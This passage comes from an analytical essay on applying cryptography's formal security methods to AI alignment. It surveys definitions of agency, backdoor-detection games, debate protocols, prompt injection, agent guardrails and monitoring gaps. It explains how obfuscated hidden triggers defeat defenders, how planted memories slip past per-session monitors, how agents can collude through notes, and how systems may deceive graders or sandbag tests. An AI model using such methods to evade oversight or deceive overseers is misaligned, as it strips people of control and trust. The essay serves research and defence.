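A mouse that has learned about either change will switch from right to left. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, perhaps by handing it out at random. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

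Kenton and colleagues turned these tests into an algorithm and proved that, under five assumptions, it correctly identifies a system's agents, their decisions and their goals. One is that every agent always chooses optimally. Another is that experimenters can change how each variable depends on the others in any way. Both assumptions are unrealistic for a large neural network acting in the world.

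A thermostat on its own is not an agent, because it would make a cold room colder if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer changes.

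"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A trained network with fixed weights may adapt only if it is retrained, so whether it counts as an agent can depend on its training process. The paper presents this dependence as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. It is awkward for safety work, because developers release the finished network and need to know what that network will pursue. A language model may adapt without retraining if its prompt describes the change, but then whether it counts as an agent depends on how the testers word that description.

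### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps them predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a decision. One assumes that the system picks at random among its k options. The other assumes that it pursues a utility function U with some degree of reliability β. For a single decision D,

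MEG = the maximum over β of E[log P_β(D) − log(1/k)],

where E is the average over what the system actually does, and P_β gives each option a probability proportional to e raised to the power β times its expected utility. When β is 0, every option is equally likely. (For several decisions, the differences add up.)

Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or its right, each equally often, and goes towards it 90% of the time. Let the utility be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, which makes the predicted chance of going towards the cheese exactly 90%. With logarithms to base 2, which give the score in bits,

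MEG = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531.

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, and their own example, a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, scores 0.19, or 0.28 bits.

| How the mouse behaves | Score with respect to the cheese, in bits |
|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese 50% of the time | 0 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.28 |
| Goes towards it 90% of the time | 0.53 |
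| Always goes towards it | 1 |
| Goes towards it 10% of the time | 0.53 |
| Always goes left, wherever the cheese is | 0 |

The fifth mouse scores as high as the third because reliably avoiding the cheese is just as unlikely to happen by accident. The last mouse scores 0 for cheese but would score one bit for its own position. MEG avoids triviality only because the investigator chooses which variables the utility function may depend on. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. If the investigator leaves out the variable the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

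In small experiments on a grid with a cliff along one edge, scores fell as the researchers made the policy more random. They also fell as the target area grew, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. But when the researchers searched for the best-fitting utility function, the scores stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the real one.

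In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections concerns a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. MEG scores every mouse in this maze 0, which seems reasonable. A stronger objection is that the same behaviour can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A tennis player's behaviour may fit the goal of winning the match and the goal of winning it by a certain margin equally well, and the grid experiment has the same ambiguity. They also point out that when two mice compete, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the work required by known methods for solving such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

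For AI safety, the more serious weakness is that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where it was measured. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns more generally that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because it may also be useful to a system with a misaligned goal. Such a system could get the maximum MEG score for pursuing its developers' goal throughout testing.

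### What capable agents must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as any policy that receives a goal and then chooses actions. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching an engineer and then alerting them, or a choice between several sequences. The paper assumes only that the agent is competent, meaning that for every such goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could achieve.

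From the choices of such an agent, one can work out how its environment behaves. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state, and let P′ be the estimate. Then

|P′ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is ½ and δ is 10%, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp 40% of the time, and we want to learn this figure from a robot's behaviour. We have the robot press the button 100 times and let it choose between two goals: the lamp lights at most 30 times, or it lights more than 30 times. A competent robot picks the second. If we replace 30 with 50, it picks the first. The number at which it switches is close to 40.

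This argument is a reduction, much like those in cryptography. It treats the policy as a black box, and the same procedure works for any sufficiently competent agent, regardless of how it was trained. It also avoids the triviality problem, because the tester supplies the goals and the agent must achieve them in the real environment. One can fit a utility function to a policy that acts at random, but that policy will not reliably achieve long sequences of goals.

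In an environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, even though their agents failed some goals completely. The original theorem covers only agents that can observe their environment's full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that cannot. Agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals remain an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal policy for such goals need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

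An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine describes, connects this work with Kenton's definition. Under certain conditions, any agent that responds nearly optimally to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The ability to adapt that Kenton and colleagues use to define agents therefore requires causal knowledge. But both theorems take the agent's goal as given, so neither provides a way to detect an unintended goal.

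### Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

Kosoy, who defended mathematical models in the argument about bridges, aims to build a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) sets out this aim and argues that any fundamental question about such agents bears on alignment.

One part of the programme is a measure of agency that deals with triviality by penalising complicated goals. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some utility function U and some initial beliefs for which every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

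K(π′) ≥ K(U) + c + g,

where c measures how contrived the initial beliefs are. Writing down the utility function "do what this policy does" takes about as much space as writing down the policy, which leaves g near zero. The rules of chess, by contrast, fit into a short program. If every program that plays at a certain level were much longer, a policy that plays at that level would have a high g.

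A reader of Kosoy's overview pointed out that a powerful optimiser can also be short. A program that plays chess by searching every continuation needs few lines of code, so perfect play would get a low score. Kosoy agreed, and regards this version as a toy model that should be replaced by a more realistic one that also counts computing time. Kosoy had also conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy has essentially only one utility function. Another reader asked whether a policy could stay optimal if the utility function were changed far away from anything the policy does. Kosoy replied that it could, for example if the change affected only what follows an action the agent never takes, so the conjecture as stated was false. Kosoy suggested repairs, much as Sloan had repaired the first definitions of secrecy.

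The programme also tries to solve the problems of embedded agents. In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an agent has beliefs about which computations the physical universe is running, so that it can locate itself among them. Kosoy uses hypotheses that only partly describe the environment, for agents too small to model all of it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies a simple case in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees the result of each choice.

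Suppose option A pays out at least 60% of the time and option B at least 40%, but the learner does not know these figures. In each round, an adversary can set the real chances anywhere above the two minimums. Somebody who knew the figures could guarantee an average payout of 60% by always choosing A, so the learner's regret over T rounds is the amount by which its expected total falls short of 0.6 × T. For a class of problems with linear constraints, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm whose regret grows roughly as √T, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large. Several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient solution.

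This result resembles a security definition more than the others do, because it guarantees a level of performance against any adversary that stays within stated limits. The limits apply to how the environment may behave, and only the learner has to be computationally efficient. But the result guarantees only reward, which doesn't help if the reward doesn't represent what people want. Kosoy and Pathak call their work a small step towards solving alignment. Kosoy has also outlined a protocol by which an AI system would learn its user's values and act on them, but so far it is a hypothesis.

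### How the candidates compare with semantic security

The criteria that cryptographers' definitions suggest give a rather discouraging picture.

| Candidate | Do independent formulations agree? | Can anyone compute it for a trained network? | Does a safety property follow? | Does it hold up under optimisation pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility and AIXI | Partly | No, AIXI is uncomputable | No | No, some utility function fits any behaviour |
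| Kenton and colleagues' causal definition | No, it conflicts with MEG | Only if testers can alter the system's environment freely | No | Not if the system recognises the test |
| MacDermott and colleagues' MEG | No, it conflicts with the causal definition | In small environments | No | Not if the system behaves well only during tests |
| Richens and colleagues' theorem | Partly, a related theorem covers adaptation | In small environments | No, it concerns knowledge and not goals | Not if the agent fails on purpose |
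| Kosoy's programme | Too early to say | Not yet | Not yet | This is the aim, with proofs so far for simple cases |

A working thermostat is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition. But if it always turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one, it gets MEG's maximum score with respect to temperature, one bit per decision.

Other formulations are closer to each other. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, represents a goal as a probability distribution over the observations an agent would like to receive. Levine shows that part of the theory becomes utility maximisation if utility is the logarithm of these probabilities. The other part is a preference for gaining information, whereas an ordinary utility maximiser values information only when it is useful. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats an agent as maximising the probability of a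 single goal event, which is expected utility maximisation with a utility of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. None of these connections is an equivalence like the one between semantic security and indistinguishability.

Abel and colleagues argue that such disagreements are unavoidable, because any judgement about agency depends on where the system's boundary is drawn and what counts as a cause, a goal or an adaptation. They support this with philosophical arguments and leave a formal proof to later work. Security definitions depend on similar choices, but cryptographers can choose cautiously by giving the adversary more access than a real attacker would have. There is no obvious equivalent for goals. If an investigator cautiously lets the utility function depend on everything, including the system's actions, every deterministic system counts as maximally goal-directed.

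Of the results so far, Richens and colleagues' theorem comes closest to the role that semantic security played. It covers every sufficiently competent agent, including those not yet built, without assuming anything about how they work. Semantic security limits what an adversary can achieve, but this theorem establishes what a capable agent must have learned. Developers could use it to extract a system's model of the world and still not know what the system would do with that model.

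None of the five candidates includes a rule for when the system has failed, comparable to the rule in cryptography for when an adversary wins. Goldwasser and Micali could state their rule without a theory of the adversary because they knew what they were protecting. A complete theory of agents would still have to be supplemented with a description of the outcomes people want to prevent and a training method that provably prevents them.

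## Separate formal threat models for AI systems

Researchers can also use cryptography's method without a general theory of agents, by writing a separate security game for each danger. They have done this for altered inputs, hidden triggers, work too complex for people to check, and agents that act on a user's behalf.

### Small changes to an input

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. A classifier f is robust at an input x, up to distance r, if

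f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The adversary may know everything about the classifier and make any change to the input within a distance limit. It wins if the classifier's answer changes. For a greyscale image whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), one common distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Some classifiers provably meet this definition. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability p, no change to the image smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, this bound is 1.16. The theorem holds against adversaries with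 unlimited computing power and needs no hardness assumption.

The guarantee does not cover stickers. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white strips on a stop sign, and a classifier labeled it a speed limit sign. A sticker that turns 100 pixels from black to white moves the image a distance of √100 = 10, far outside the guarantee, although any driver would still see a stop sign. Raising the limit to 10 would also cover an adversary who uses the same 100 pixels to repaint the number on a speed limit sign, and in that case the label should change. Distance is easy to measure, but it does not separate the changes people would ignore from those that should change the label.

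Defences without proofs have fared badly. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in 2017. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they fully broke six of nine newer defences and partially broke a seventh. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more in 2020, and in 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues got past twelve defences against malicious prompts for language models.

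### Hidden triggers

A developer may receive a model that behaves normally except on a secret input, the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game in which a defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The game concerns a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
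2. A referee draws the trigger at random from that distribution and shows it to the attacker.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and must say which.

The class is defendable if some strategy lets the defender win almost every time, even against an attacker who knows the strategy. The defender can read the function's full description.

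Suppose the functions are alarms that go off above some temperature, and temperatures are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The attacker picks an alarm set to 60, and the trigger turns out to be 30. To make the alarm go off at 30, the attacker has to lower the setting to 30, which also changes the answer for the 30% of inputs between 30 and 60. If the attacker may change only 1%, a backdoor is possible only when the trigger falls within one degree of 60, which happens 2% of the time.

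The attacker has more options when the class of functions is richer. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of answers. The alarms have a VC dimension of 1. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability 1 − VC × ε, up to a constant factor in the second term, and that no defender can do better. The defender samples the function's answers on a few random inputs, predicts from them how a normal function would answer the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions differ from the actual answer, the defender reports a trigger.

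This strategy takes exponential time. An efficient version exists for any class that a program can learn efficiently from examples, but not for general circuits, which include every efficient program. For general circuits, the attacker's original function uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input. The altered function contains a damaged copy of the key that works on every input except the trigger, for which the attacker has stored the opposite bit. The attacker then scrambles both programs with an obfuscator, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. Without the undamaged key, the defender cannot tell what the bit should have been. Assuming that one-way functions and secure obfuscators exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

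Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, one input in 2ᵏ reaches a given leaf k questions deep. Suppose the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The trees f and f* disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, so the depths of those leaves must add up to at least 60. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input goes 30 or more questions deep less than once in a million times. The trigger's leaf is therefore almost certainly shallower than 30 in f and deeper than 30 in f*, so the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches.

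Christiano and colleagues chose this problem as an analogy for a system that cooperates only while it detects signs of training. They point out that the random trigger does not fit the analogy. The proof needs the trigger to be random, because an attacker who chose f after seeing it could start with a function that already singled it out, and then move the exception somewhere else. In a trained system, the bad behaviour arises from the training data and the model's design, and no referee draws the trigger. A defence that learns what a normal function would do may also repeat the process that caused the problem. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that inspect how the function reached its answer, such as the depth check, but they have few examples. Developers can also examine the whole training process, an advantage that the game leaves out.

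### Debate as an interactive proof

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier checks a claim by questioning a powerful prover it does not trust. Complexity theorists have shown that such a verifier can check extremely long computations, but their proofs use the exact code of the computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems become false when some steps consult a black box, such as a person who judges whether a contract clause is clear. Adding a second prover to argue the opposite side restores much of the verifier's power. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, but they assumed that the provers had unlimited computing power.

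In doubly-efficient debate, one system writes out every step of a computation, and the other identifies a step it disputes. The verifier checks only that step, asking a person if necessary, so the number of human judgements does not grow with the number of steps. The honest side needs only slightly more time than the computation itself, even when the dishonest side has unlimited time.

People often disagree, so a second version lets the first system state a probability. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, it might exclude a study and predict that 75% of people would call the study flawed. If its opponent objects, the verifier asks a sample of people and compares the result with 75%. Small errors in many such predictions could add up, so the theorem assumes that if every human probability shifts by at most x, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times x, where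 K is a fixed limit.

The number of judgements then grows as K², whatever the length of the work. But the constants are large, and with those in the published protocol, K = 1 already takes about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Irving and colleagues have also checked a version of the theorem by computer, with different constants. The theorem also assumes that the systems can predict human judgement accurately, and that a person with enough patience could have checked the whole written argument. It does not cover people who are consistently wrong about some questions.

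Writing everything out takes a lot of work, so other protocols let a debater break a claim into parts and argue about only one of them. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting a false claim so that the honest debater can't feasibly find the false part, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly check that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one range contains a factor. But to say which, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and RSA relies on that being hard.

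*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments by changing the second debater's task. Alice splits the claim into parts, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. She earns a reward if later rounds, and finally a human judge, prove her right. If one of ten parts is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, for which Bob is off by only 10 percentage points, and if she splits that part the same way in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Alice therefore cannot gain from an argument she knows is flawed.

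The proof uses indistinguishability again. For any strategy of Alice's, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can produce probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. But honest arguments must be stable, meaning that if each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug and the claim is that most do. Reversing the majority requires overturning 17 of the 66, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 support it, overturning any one is enough, so ρ is 50. An unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose, but it doesn't help a dishonest one.

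Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true only asymptotically. The bound on his size grows as 2³ᑫ/η², where q is the number of parts and η is the error allowed in Alice's payoff. For ten parts and an error of 1/10,000, that factor alone is about 10¹⁷. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him uses the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds him.

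An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and became co-authors. In October 2026, with Brown-Cohen, they published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice now states which parts are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too unstable, in which case she loses, or picks a part to examine further. If Alice claims that 66 studies are supportive when there is really no majority, at least 17 of those claims are false, so a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time. With five levels of such claims, exposing a lie would take on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, attempts, whereas the full tree would contain 99⁵, or 9.5 billion, claims.

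This protocol works on every question, whereas the earlier one worked only on average, and Bob no longer has to tailor his strategy to Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better for such arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box, so further progress requires assumptions about how people judge. The protocol is still poorly suited to long mathematical proofs, because one false step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such proofs to a computer proof checker.

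Debate also assumes that the two systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic and return to a single prover. If the final answer would stay the same even if a fraction ε of the human judgements were wrong, the verifier can spot-check about 1/ε judgements. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) turns a debate into a single-prover proof by letting the verifier run the honest opponent itself, so some limits on such proofs also apply to debate.

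Li and colleagues show that stability is equivalent to a quantity that complexity theorists had already studied, and that the condition Chen and colleagues used is a special case of it. Similar agreement between definitions also supported semantic security. Here, though, the agreement covers which arguments people can check but not what makes an answer good.

### Villa and colleagues' games for AI systems

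In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) try to cover chatbots, classifiers and agents with one pair of games. They describe each system with two kinds of algorithm, LEARN and INFER. LEARN updates the model over several rounds, each time using data drawn from a source, the set of everything available to learn from. INFER takes the trained model, the user's prompt, and a context, such as a web page or the developer's instructions, and returns a result.

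An agent responds to a request by writing a program. If a user asks for a summary of unread emails, the program might fetch them and pass the text back to the model with an instruction to summarise it. The emails are then part of the model's input, and one of them could contain instructions planted by an attacker. This attack is called prompt injection.

A specification predicate φ takes the prompt, context and result and returns 1 if the result is acceptable and 0 if it is not. It covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. Villa and colleagues say that nobody can implement φ, because neither correctness nor usefulness "can be algorithmically defined" for such general systems. They give the example of a user who asks when their next meeting is and gets the correct but useless answer that it is the one after the current meeting.

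In the completeness game, nobody interferes with training. An efficient program then chooses a prompt and a context without seeing the model, and the system answers. The system is p-complete if, for every such program, the answer satisfies φ with probability at least p.

The security game adds an adversary, which always chooses the prompt. Four flags determine what else it can do.

| Flag | What it allows the adversary to do |
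|---|---|
| see_model | Inspect the model after a given round of training |
| inject_learn | Replace the training data in a given round |
| inject_infer | Choose the context |
| black_box | Put questions to the trained model before attacking |

The adversary wins if the result violates φ. A second predicate, ψ, excludes trivial wins, such as training the model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. Since even an undisturbed system fails with probability up to 1 − p, the advantage is

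Adv = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p).

If a system is 99% complete and an adversary makes it fail 31% of the time, the adversary's advantage is 0.30.

The two games overlap because completeness already requires acceptable answers to every prompt and context, including malicious ones, that an efficient program can devise without access to the model. An attacker who plants instructions in an email but never sees or queries the model therefore cannot have a positive advantage, and if the attack often works, the system was not 99% complete.

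### Splitting the specification in two

Cryptographers build large systems from parts they have analysed separately, and Villa and colleagues want to split φ into parts in the same way. Suppose φ requires a result to satisfy both φ₁ (say, harmlessness) and φ₂ (say, helpfulness). A "creative" system proposes a result that should satisfy φ₂, and a "boring" system checks whether it satisfies φ₁. The user receives the result if the boring system accepts it, and an empty answer otherwise.

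Their theorem states that if both systems are complete and secure, so is the combination. The failure probabilities simply add up:

1 − p ≤ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂).

If the boring system is 99% complete and the creative one 98%, the combination should be at least 97% complete. The advantages add up in a similar way.

The proof has a gap, however. Suppose the creative system always gives helpful answers that reveal somebody's password, and the boring system correctly rejects them all. Neither has failed at its task, but the user never gets an answer. The theorem therefore holds only if an empty answer is acceptable under φ. If it always is, a system that refuses everything is perfectly complete and secure. A repaired theorem would need another condition, for example that the creative system's proposals are usually harmless.

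The judge may also be hard to build. Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2025, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient filter separate from the model can catch all harmful content for every possible model. Villa and colleagues accept that the boring system may need to be about as complex as the creative one.

### Private training data and useful models

Villa and colleagues also prove that a strict form of privacy for training data conflicts with usefulness. In their privacy game, an adversary supplies all but one of the n training examples and two candidates for the last. A coin toss decides which candidate is added, and the adversary inspects the trained model and guesses which one it was. Its advantage here is its probability of guessing correctly minus one half.

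Suppose we train a classifier on n labelled pictures of cats and dogs, then retrain it repeatedly, swapping one more label each time until all are reversed. If no adversary has an advantage above ε, each swap can change the model's behaviour only slightly, and n swaps can change it at most n times as much. But a useful system would learn the reversed labels as readily as the original ones, so its answers should also reverse. Because the model's behaviour can change so little, its accuracy can be at most ½ + nε. With 10,000 pictures and an advantage of one in a million, that limit is 51%, barely better than guessing.

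This argument has the same structure as Goldwasser and Micali's proof, which changed one message into another bit by bit. It assumes that the system treats "cat" and "dog" as arbitrary names, so it does not directly apply to a model that has already learned what the words mean. The bound rules out the negligible advantages that cryptographers usually require, but not the small, fixed losses that differential privacy permits. For an accuracy of 99%, it allows an advantage as small as 0.00005.

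Villa and colleagues would treat only some training data as confidential. Developers could remove the confidential data before training, limit who may use the model, or make φ reject answers that reveal it. Each option requires somebody to recognise confidential information, another judgement that φ leaves unspecified.

### Rules that a program can check

Agent developers can avoid an uncomputable φ by enforcing a narrower rule that a program can check. Villa and colleagues compare four designs from 2025 (FIDES, Progent, Conseca and ControlValve), all of which place checks around a language model that is not fully trusted.

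| Design | What it checks | Weakness that Villa and colleagues identify |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Labels on all data that show how secret and how trustworthy it is | The agent may halt if no plan satisfies the rules, and nobody knows how often this happens |
| Progent | Which tools the agent may use, and how | Attacks through the agent's text output |
| Conseca | Each action, against a policy written for the task | Harmful sequences of individually harmless actions |
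| ControlValve | Whether actions follow a sequence approved in advance | A language model writes the rules and may make them too loose |

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a cryptographer's threat model because it treats the AI model itself as the adversary. This adversary may be smarter than its overseers, know all the rules, and split a forbidden plan into innocent-looking steps. Before the agent acts, a separate program translates the action into logical statements, checks whether it would violate a fixed set of safety rules, and blocks it if it would. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's goals.

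In tests with bank transfers and an attempt to steal company data, no attack succeeded and the checker blocked no legitimate action. Each check took 0.44 milliseconds on average. These are only two scenarios, both chosen by the designers. The proof assumes that the agent cannot bypass the checker or alter its rules, and it does not cover side channels. A rule against any single transfer above $10,000 would still allow ten transfers of $9,000. The checker can stop them if somebody has written a rule limiting the total, but it cannot detect that such a rule is missing.

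### Dangers between the models

AI safety has no equivalent of Canetti's composition theorem that covers all these games. Villa and colleagues' theorem, even once repaired, combines two systems only within a single game. The other results measure safety in different quantities, such as a distance between images or a debater's average reward, and nobody knows how to convert one into another.

One threat model can also assume the solution to a problem that is unsolved in another. Suppose a developer uses two copies of the same language model as debaters, and training has given both the same hidden trigger. When the trigger appears in a question, both may stop trying to win, and the debate theorems don't cover the case where neither debater is honest. To rely on the theorems, the developer would first have to detect the trigger, which may be infeasible for general circuits.

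*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into a grid to look for gaps, using seven layers of an agent system, from the underlying model to its governance, and four timescales on which attacks take effect. Seven of the 28 cells contained no published defence, although three of them contained documented attacks. Chu sorted the papers alone and warns that individual counts could be off by one, so the number of empty cells is uncertain. The survey also includes a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is nearly true by definition, but it matters for slow attacks. A document that an agent reads today can plant a false memory that changes its behaviour weeks later, when a monitor that checks one session at a time detects nothing unusual.

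Several agents can also cause harm together while each obeys its own rules. Suppose one agent may read salary records but not send email, and another may send email but not read the records. If the first can leave notes for the second, the two can leak the salaries without either breaking a rule. Labels like those in FIDES could prevent this, but only if they stay attached to the salary figures when the first agent rewrites them in a note and the second copies them into an email.

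## Where AI misalignment differs from code-breaking

Cryptographers had some advantages that AI safety researchers lack. They knew what they wanted to protect, they could design schemes to suit their proofs, and they had decades to correct their mistakes. AI developers may have one large advantage too, because their most dangerous adversary, a misaligned AI, does not exist unless they build it.

### Saying what is good

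Goldwasser and Micali could define secrecy without considering the content of messages, so their definition applies equally to a love letter and a bank transfer. A definition of good behaviour, however, has to specify which outcomes are good. In Villa and colleagues' games, φ determines this, but nobody can implement φ.

Aaronson met this problem during his two years working on alignment at OpenAI. His colleagues hoped that theorems about interactive proofs would show how a weak verifier could force a powerful AI system to tell the truth. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson points out that these theorems need a mathematical statement to verify, and suggests that formalising "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" may be 90% of the problem. Goldwasser had the same difficulty when she turned to AI. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections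 Will Always Have Holes*, she says she doesn't know what aligning a system with human values means, since those values "seem to be a moving target".

Shah once said he would be more optimistic about theory if there were a mathematical definition of safety that did not leave the hard part in an undefined term, or a program, however slow, that could label any AI system safe or unsafe in a way he would trust. For encryption, such a program exists in principle. It could run every adversary up to a given size against a scheme and record the highest advantage. Nobody could write an equivalent program for AI by filling in φ with a guess.

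One reply is to aim only to rule out egregious misalignment, Christiano's term for an AI system strategically deceiving people and resisting their attempts to correct it. Developers could try to do this without settling what a good outcome is. Christiano considers egregious misalignment an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode", and thinks it should be avoidable however the empirical facts turn out. He compares it to insecure software, which is common but results from mistakes that programmers could have avoided. A reader objected that strong optimisation for almost any goal produces egregious misalignment by default. The reader added that programmers know how to avoid the usual security holes, but nobody can yet describe in detail how to write code that avoids egregious misalignment.

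Narrower targets, such as deception, avoid most disputes about values but may still be hard to define. A seller who says that a car has never crashed, knowing that it has, is deceiving the buyer. It is less clear whether a seller who talks about the low mileage and never mentions the crash is doing so too. Shah doubts that words such as "deception" have a formal definition that would let a checker be right every time, though he thinks people can reliably recognise the extreme cases. An exact definition would probably also refer to what the system believes and is trying to achieve, so it would need some of the theory of goals that cryptographers managed without.

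### An adversary that developers create

People try to break codes whatever the designer does, but a misaligned AI system exists only if somebody trains it. Christiano made this point when he told Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked in both cryptography and AI safety, that alignment seemed to be more about "avoiding the introduction of adversarial consequentialists", meaning systems that plan against their developers. Christiano added that he wasn't sure this problem behaves like security.

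Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, develops the objection. If a filter blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will study the other 1%, and soon the filter will block almost nothing. But if a training method produces a system with acceptable values 99% of the time, Pope considers the problem nearly solved, because the training process does not adapt to defeat the method. He accepts that developers need to secure finished systems against users who attack them, but he denies that a system normally attacks itself. ChatGPT, for example, does not steer ordinary conversations towards the strange prompts that would make it break its rules.

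Pope also thinks perfect robustness is the wrong standard. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make any human act badly, but people do not conclude that all humans are misaligned. They care whether someone seeks out such situations or avoids them. He imagines a parenting book that teaches parents to prove their children have exactly the intended goals, and thinks it would give terrible advice.

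The 99% figure is less reassuring if developers use the method many times. If each of 100 separately trained systems has an independent 1% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 63%. Whether developers can accept this risk depends on how much harm one such system could do. Pope agrees that a badly misaligned system would become a real adversary once it existed, but he argues that it could not sabotage the earlier work meant to prevent it.

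Alex Turner, who publishes as TurnTrout, attributes the adversary to particular designs. In one, a grader scores plans and the AI system looks for the plan with the highest score. In another, the system searches all possible plans for the one that maximises a utility function set by its developers. Suppose the developers want diamonds, and the grader is a simulation of a very clever person who estimates how many diamonds each plan will yield. The system will then prefer a plan that tricks this person into giving a huge estimate over one that produces many diamonds. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner observes that such a system never cared about diamonds, only about the estimate.

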